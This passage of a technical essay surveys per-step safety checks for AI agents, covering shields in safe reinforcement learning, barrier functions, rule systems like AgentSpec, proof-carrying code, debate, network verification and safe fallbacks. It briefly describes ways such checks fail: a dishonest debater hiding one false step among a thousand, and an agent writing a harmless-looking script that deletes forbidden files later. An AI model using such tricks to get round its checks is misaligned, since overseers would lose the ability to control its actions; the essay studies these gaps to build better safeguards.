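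In their example, a moderator wants to reduce polarisation among five users: two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects the groups. The moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Outcomes have negative scores, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Steps ahead | Sanction only the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
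| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector without foreseeing the resentment that builds up later, which leads to a regret of about 0.32. Looking further ahead solves this only if the moderator's model represents the connector separately. If the model groups the connector with the extremists, the moderator has to treat all three alike, and the regret is the same however far ahead the moderator looks. Similarly, extra computing time would not help a safety check if its model represented two different valves as one.

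Kanwal and colleagues also reinterpret ethical theories as ways of making decisions with limited computation. Rules against certain actions reduce the number of plans to compare, and virtue ethics replaces lookahead with learned habits.

The framework has little bearing on NP-hardness, because its simple cost model deliberately leaves out the worst-case computation needed to search through plans. It also assumes that the agent knows how the world works. A strategy counts as efficient if no other strategy within the agent's resource limits does at least as well in nearly all likely situations and better in some. A strategy that differed only in preventing a very unlikely catastrophe might not count as an improvement under this definition, even though its expected regret would be lower.

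### Whether to start from unlimited computation

If an impossible calculation can serve as a standard, researchers might learn from studying agents with unlimited computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have defended this approach to AI safety. They argue that if researchers can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computation, they don't yet understand it, and that faster methods won't help.

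Yudkowsky uses chess as one example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could really play it, because the moves of a game don't follow from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it could search every line of play to the end. That program was useless in practice, but it made clear what a practical program should approximate, and Shannon went on to discuss how to do that.

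Critics from the bounded-rationality tradition reply that unlimited computation is a misleading starting point. One told Soares that assuming it creates paradoxes that real agents don't face, such as when two agents with unlimited resources try to predict each other. This critic would start with finite resources and see what happens as they grow. The critic also argued that more computing power can make the safety problem harder, because the agent will use it to consider more hypotheses and look further ahead. Soares answered that an agent can always leave extra computing power unused, so having it can't in itself make the problem harder.

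*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey from the same research tradition as Soares and Yudkowsky, sides with the theorists on method. In it, a programmer complains that nobody could run a certain abstract model, and a theorist answers that the aim is to understand something that also matters for models people can run. But the survey adds that an assumption that makes a model impossible to run can also make it too unrealistic.

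The main example in *Embedded Agency* is AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent that stands outside its world and is larger than it. A real agent is part of its world and much smaller, so it can't hold an exact description of that world, and the truth is missing from its set of hypotheses. According to the paper, the agent's probabilities may then be unreliable, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may fail to identify what causes what. Such an agent needs more than an approximation to AIXI, because it faces problems that AIXI doesn't have.

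More computing time can even make one of these problems worse. Imagine an agent that can take either \$5 or \$10, knows its own program, and looks for proofs about what each choice would lead to. One version of this agent always takes the \$5 if it searches for long enough, because it finds a valid proof that taking the \$10 would bring it nothing. The proven statement is true only because the agent never takes the \$10, and an "if–then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. A check that reasons about its own agent in this way could reject a good action for the same kind of reason, and a faster computer would not correct the error.

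If a design fails even with unlimited computation, a faster algorithm won't fix it. Winfield's indecisive rescue robot had this kind of fault. Success with unlimited computation is weaker evidence, because the proof may depend on assumptions that no real agent satisfies. For instance, if the water plant has a pipe that none of the Bayesian guardrail's theories include, the exact probability of harm in the agent's model could be zero while the basement floods through that pipe.

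## Checks prepared in advance or made simple

Designers can do the hard part of an agent's safety check in advance, much as people on land did the astronomy for Mill's sailors before they sailed. This calculation can take weeks on a large computer, but the agent only looks up the result, so the words "before every step" in premise 1 of the NP-hardness objection are no longer true. Sometimes a simpler test can replace the calculation altogether, or the agent can do the work of proving that its own plan is safe.

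### Shields

A shield is a component that blocks any action that would leave the agent without a guaranteed way to stay safe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield before the agent starts to learn or act (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). They treat safety as a game in which the agent chooses an action and the environment then chooses among the results that the model allows. They assume that the environment always makes the worst choice, so the shield does not depend on how likely each result is.

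Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the method with a delivery drone. In a simplified version of their example, the drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, and buildings fill column 5 from row A to row D. The drone can move one cell north or one cell east, but the wind may push either move to the northeast. A computer marks every cell from which the wind could force a crash, working backwards from the buildings:

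1. It marks 4A, 4B and 4C. From 4A, for example, a move north may end in the building at 5B, and a move east ends in 5A or 5B.
2. It marks 3A and 3B, because from there either move may end in a cell marked in the first round.
3. It marks 2A for the same reason.
4. It finds no more cells to mark and stops.

The shield allows a move only if it can't take the drone into a building or a marked cell. In 1A it allows north but blocks east, which could take the drone to 2A, a marked cell, even though the nearest building would still be three cells away. To check a move in flight, the drone reads one entry in a table of 72, one for each move from each cell, without looking ahead.

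If the model is right and the drone starts in an unmarked cell, it will never hit a building, whatever its learning algorithm does. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking it would create a risk of harm that the agent could not remove later. Their shield for a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs took two seconds to compute.

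#### How the table grows

The marking takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the model has to list its states. If other drones share the airspace, the shield has to track each one's position, and every extra drone multiplies the number of states by 36.

| Drones | States | Table size at one bit per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 9 bytes |
| 2 | 1,296 | 324 bytes |
| 5 | about 60 million | 15 megabytes |
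| 10 | about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ | about 900 terabytes |

The table would take up about 120 kilobytes for the water plant with 15 valves, but about $2.5 \times 10^{32}$ bits for the plant with 100 valves and 200 actions. Nobody can compute or store a table that large, so preparing it in advance does not avoid the hardness of compact models. When the model consists of rules, deciding whether the agent can win such a game is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time method exists even if P equals NP. Könighofer and colleagues put the present limit for shields at billions of states.

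Designers can often shrink the model first by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) does this for the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which ghosts chase a player who collects dots in a maze. The full game has about $10^{50}$ states, mostly because each dot may or may not still be there. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and leaving them out reduces the number of states to about $10^{12}$. Looking only ten steps ahead and treating each ghost separately then splits the problem into many models of about a million states each. For the largest maze, with four ghosts, the computation took about five and a half hours on one processor.

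In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the agent's win rate in training games from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield greatly improved its scores. Ten steps were too few to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the agent.

Another approach keeps all the variables but splits up the harm. In *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games*, Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016) divide the definition of an error into several smaller errors, each of which depends on only some of the variables. They solve a small game for each error and then combine the solutions, storing sets of states as compact diagrams instead of lists. Combining the solutions takes further work, because an agent with one pump may be able to keep either of two basements dry but not both. The method solved many of their test problems faster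 than solving a single large game did, but it helps only when the harm can be divided.

There is some evidence that shields contain a lot of repetition. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses decision trees to explain why a shield blocks an action, and the trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

#### Shields that allow some risk

A shield that assumes the worst case can be useless if harm is always possible. If a freak gust could carry the drone anywhere, the computer would mark every cell. Jansen and colleagues therefore store, for each action, the lowest probability of harm that the agent can still achieve after taking it. Their shield allows an action if its risk is at most $1/\delta$ times the risk of the safest action. With $\delta = 0.5$, it allows risks of up to 2% when the safest action carries a 1% risk, and up to 60% when the safest action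 carries a 30% risk.

Könighofer and colleagues show that an agent can exceed a fixed limit on the risk, even though such a limit looks stricter. In their example, the agent chooses at each of four steps between action A, which is safe, and action B, which leads to harm with probability 10%. The designers accept a total risk of 10%. At every step, taking B now and A from then on stays within this limit, so the shield always allows B. An agent that always takes B comes to harm with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

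*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves with a very small example that this problem has no perfect solution, because no shield can both guarantee a risk limit and leave alone every agent that meets it. In a water plant version of the example, a coin flip decides each morning whether pump 1 or pump 2 runs. Each pump has a safe setting and a reckless one that is certain to flood the basement, and the designers accept a 50% chance of a flood. An agent that is reckless only with pump 1 meets this limit, and so does one that is reckless only with pump 2. When pump 1 is running and the agent chooses the reckless setting, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done with pump 2. If it allows the reckless setting for both pumps, an agent that always chooses that setting is certain to flood the basement. If it blocks the setting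 for either pump, it interferes with an agent that meets the limit.

This theorem holds however much computing power is available. Designers can still have the guarantee if they accept some unnecessary blocking. Heck and colleagues build shields that start strict and add permissions for particular histories only while the total risk stays within the limit. In their experiments, these shields were much less restrictive than the simplest safe ones, but they can need large collections of histories. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, 2025) describes a method that also gives a strict guarantee, during both training and use, by adding information to each state of the model.

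All these guarantees hold only if the model of the dangers is correct. The guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* requires only a set of theories that includes the true model, but it has to perform a difficult search at run time. Shields also require information about which state the agent is in. When sensors show only part of the state, Könighofer and colleagues suggest allowing only actions that the designers can show to be safe, which also blocks some harmless ones.

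For small problems, computing the risks is no longer the main work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) provide software that calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then applies the shield automatically. They describe the model of the environment as the main thing users must still supply. In their demonstration with slippery floors near lava, the software generates the model from the game's definition, but no such definition exists for a water plant, let alone for an open environment.

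### Conditions that are quick to test

For some checks, the designers have found a simple condition that guarantees safety, so the check needs neither a table nor a forecast. Control engineers do this with a barrier function, a formula that gives each state a safety margin, which must never fall below zero.

For example, a robot trolley is driving towards a tank. It is $d$ metres away, its speed is $v$ metres a second, and braking reduces its speed by one metre a second every second. It needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so a suitable margin is

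$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

The trolley checks its next action every half second. At a distance of 10 metres and a speed of 3 metres a second, its margin is 5.5. If it accelerates by half a metre a second over the next half second, it will be 8.375 metres away with a margin of 2.25, so the check allows this. Accelerating again would bring it to 6.5 metres with a margin of −1.5, so the check blocks it. Braking never reduces the margin, so the trolley always has at least one permitted action and will never hit the tank, even though the check predicts only half a second ahead.

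Many controllers use a stricter version,

$$h_{\text{next}} \geq (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{now}},$$

which lets the agent give up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its margin in one step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the margin after the first step would have to be at least 2.75, so the check would already have refused to let the trolley accelerate. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada applied a condition of this kind to adaptive cruise control in 2014.

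The formula is hard to find. Designers must show that from every state with a margin of zero or more, some action keeps the margin at zero or more. Even deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is ever negative is NP-hard, so this proof can take a lot of computation, but designers only have to do it once. The condition may also forbid useful actions. The trolley's formula measures only the distance to the tank, so it would prevent the trolley from driving quickly past the tank's side.

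#### Rules for language-model agents

Nobody has a barrier function for an agent that writes code or sends emails, but designers can still test its actions against rules. A simple example is the deontological test of Lindner and colleagues, which looks up the value of each action in a plan and runs in linear time.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a more practical system, in which each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to test, and what to do if they hold. For example, when the agent is about to run a command, a rule might test whether the command deletes files outside the project folder and, if so, ask the user for permission. In experiments, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and all the hazardous actions by simulated household robots. The checks added only milliseconds to each step.

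These results depend on good rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robots, they caught about 71% of the risky cases, and about 4% of their alarms were false. More computing time would not have caught the rest. Rules also tend to describe what a harmful action looks like rather than what it leads to. An agent forbidden to delete certain files could write a harmless-looking script that deletes them next week. To catch this, the designers need either a rule against scripts of that kind, which would block many useful ones, or a forecast of what the script will do, which requires the original calculation.

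### Proofs supplied by the agent

A check can avoid the search for a proof by leaving that work to the agent. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this idea in 1996 under the name of proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating system to run small programs from untrusted sources, such as filters for network traffic, without monitoring every instruction:

1. The operating system publishes its safety rules, such as which parts of memory a program may read.
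2. The author of the program attaches a formal proof that it obeys them.
3. The system works out from the program itself exactly what the proof has to show.
4. A small checker goes through the proof line by line, and the program runs only if every line is valid.

The check doesn't depend on trusting the program's author. If someone alters the program, the old proof will fail unless the new version also obeys the rules. Checking time is roughly proportional to the length of the proof, and for Necula and Lee's filters it was milliseconds.

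If a per-step check requires the agent to prove that its plan follows the published rules, the agent's extra computing time helps the designers, because the agent has to spend it on finding the proof. The check will still reject any safe plan that has no short proof, or whose proof the agent can't find. The proof covers only the published rules, so a program that obeys every rule about memory may still send the wrong command to a valve.

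#### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei showed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that a judge with little computing time could answer much harder questions if two powerful agents argued opposite sides. The water-plant agent might claim that it can keep the basement dry for the next ten steps, whichever of the plant's 20 pumps fails at each step. There are about $10^{13}$ possible sequences of failures, so a check can't go through them all.

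In a debate, an opponent names the first pump to fail, the agent names its response, and they continue in turn for ten rounds. The judge then simulates this one ten-step sequence to see whether the basement floods. This gives the right answer because the agent has a good response to whatever the opponent says if the claim is true, and a perfect opponent can always choose failures that lead to a flood if it is false.

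Every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a game with polynomially many rounds. A polynomial-time judge can therefore settle any PSPACE question if both sides play perfectly, but perfect play is itself PSPACE-hard. The judge has less to do because the theorem assumes that the debaters can do the hard part. If the opponent overlooks the one dangerous sequence, the judge will accept a false claim.

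Later work deals with debaters whose computing power is also limited. A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into a thousand smaller ones, only one of which is wrong, and the honest debater may be unable to find the wrong one. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, divides the claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

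The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't need to find the error itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of a thousand steps is slightly off isn't stable. Each round also takes time, so debate would suit occasional high-stakes decisions better than the control of a robot that acts twice a second.

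### Verifying the policy once

If designers could prove before deployment that an agent's policy never chooses a harmful action, the agent would need no per-step check. The theorems of Yao and Agarwal show that this is hard in general, but engineers have done it for some small neural networks.

The best-known example began as a lookup table. Engineers developing ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, calculated its advice in advance for a vast number of situations. The table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for the aircraft's hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than three megabytes. But a network may give bad advice in situations between those in the table. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues set out to prove that the networks met certain requirements, such as never advising "clear of conflict"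 when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

The paper also proves that checking such properties is NP-complete. These networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a few units can represent a clause such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$":

$$1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2 - (1 - x_3)\bigr).$$

For each clause in a 3-SAT formula, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the clause's alternatives holds and 0 if none does. If the formula has 300 clauses, the network adds up 300 of these values, and extra units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The total can reach 300 only if the formula has a solution, so a fast way to find the network's highest possible output would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

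Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units. Once a verifier has fixed which units are on and which are off, the remaining problem is a linear program, but there are $2^{300}$ on-off patterns. Verifiers avoid most of them by first calculating the range of inputs that each unit can receive in the situations they are checking. If only 20 units could be either on or off within those ranges, at most about a million patterns remain. Some of the first proofs took hours, while current verifiers complete nearly all the standard checks on these networks in under two minutes.

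Verifiers can handle much larger networks if the question is narrow. Their annual competition has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the verifiers only had to determine whether small changes to particular images would change the classification. Leading language models are far larger and use a different design, the transformer. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of one class of transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. No polynomial-time method can solve it, even if P equals NP. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the models in common use, because they blend information from many positions in the text, whereas each attention unit in this class copies information from exactly one.

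Ordinary software is more promising. Although verifying arbitrary programs is undecidable, programmers can rewrite a program until it is easy to prove correct. The proofs also have limited scope, and some show only that a program never crashes with a memory error on inputs up to a fixed size. Researchers spent about 20 person-years on a machine-checked proof that the operating-system kernel seL4 meets its specification. Language models can now write some proofs of this kind, which could greatly reduce the work. Trying to prove a program correct also tends to reveal bugs.

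For an AI agent, such proofs could cover the code around the neural network, including the shield, the rule checker and the program that carries out the agent's commands. They would show that a blocked action stays blocked, but they can't show that the shield blocks the right actions, because that depends on its model of the world. Similarly, the ACAS Xu proofs show what advice the network gives, but not that following it will prevent a collision. An agent that keeps learning also needs a new proof every time its network changes.

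### Short horizons and safe defaults

A check can also save work by looking only a few steps ahead. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no method can decide whether an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent will ever behave catastrophically. For any fixed number of steps, however, a randomised method can verify safety in polynomial time. Nayebi suggests verifying a short stretch, letting the agent act, and then verifying the next.

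This result is compatible with the hardness of prediction only if the method allows some error, because detecting every possible harm, however unlikely, would require solving 3-SAT. Like forward simulation, the method can rule out a risk of one in a thousand far more easily than a risk of one in $10^{30}$.

Nayebi's own design for a corrigible agent requires very little prediction. The agent has five goals in strict order of priority:

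1. wait for human approval
2. keep the off-switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid large or irreversible effects
5. do the task

No gain on the task can make up for a loss on any of the first four goals. One reader objected that such an agent might never get past its first goal, since almost any action slightly changes the expected result for that goal, so the lower goals would never count. Nayebi replied that the safety goals test a single step, and that the agent fully meets the first by waiting and can turn to the others once a person approves the action. Single-step tests are quick, but like other checks that make no forecast, they can miss delayed harm. Waiting for approval also limits the agent to the speed at which people can answer.

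A short horizon has a more general weakness. In the PAC-MAN experiment, every step may look safe for the next ten steps until the ghosts have closed all the exits. To prevent this, designers can require that the agent always has a way to stop safely. Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues (2020) developed such a method for self-driving cars in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. The car begins a manoeuvre only after verifying both the manoeuvre and a fallback that would bring it safely to a standstill. If the next calculation doesn't finish in time, the car carries out the verified fallback.

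This answers premise 3. Even if the calculation doesn't finish within one step, the agent doesn't have to act unchecked or freeze wherever it is. It does lose some useful actions, because it can't enter any situation that lacks a verified way out, even if a longer calculation would have found one.

The method requires a safe state in which the agent can stop. A car can usually pull over, but Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank that has no such state. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to one litre a second flows out, and between one and two litres a second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank may run dry if the agent leaves the valve shut, or overflow if the agent leaves it open.

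The safe default therefore has to depend on the water level. The shield for this tank took less than a second to compute. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres, enough to fill a tank that holds 94. When the level is too low, the shield opens the valve itself and keeps it open until the tank holds at least four litres. In another of their experiments, the shield makes a video-game submarine surface before its oxygen runs out.

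Like the check, a default of this kind needs a model of the environment, and the designers have to prepare the default for every state the agent might reach. An unexpected event can still put the agent in a state where no action is safe enough. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the lowest-risk actions, so the agent can still act, but without the guarantee.
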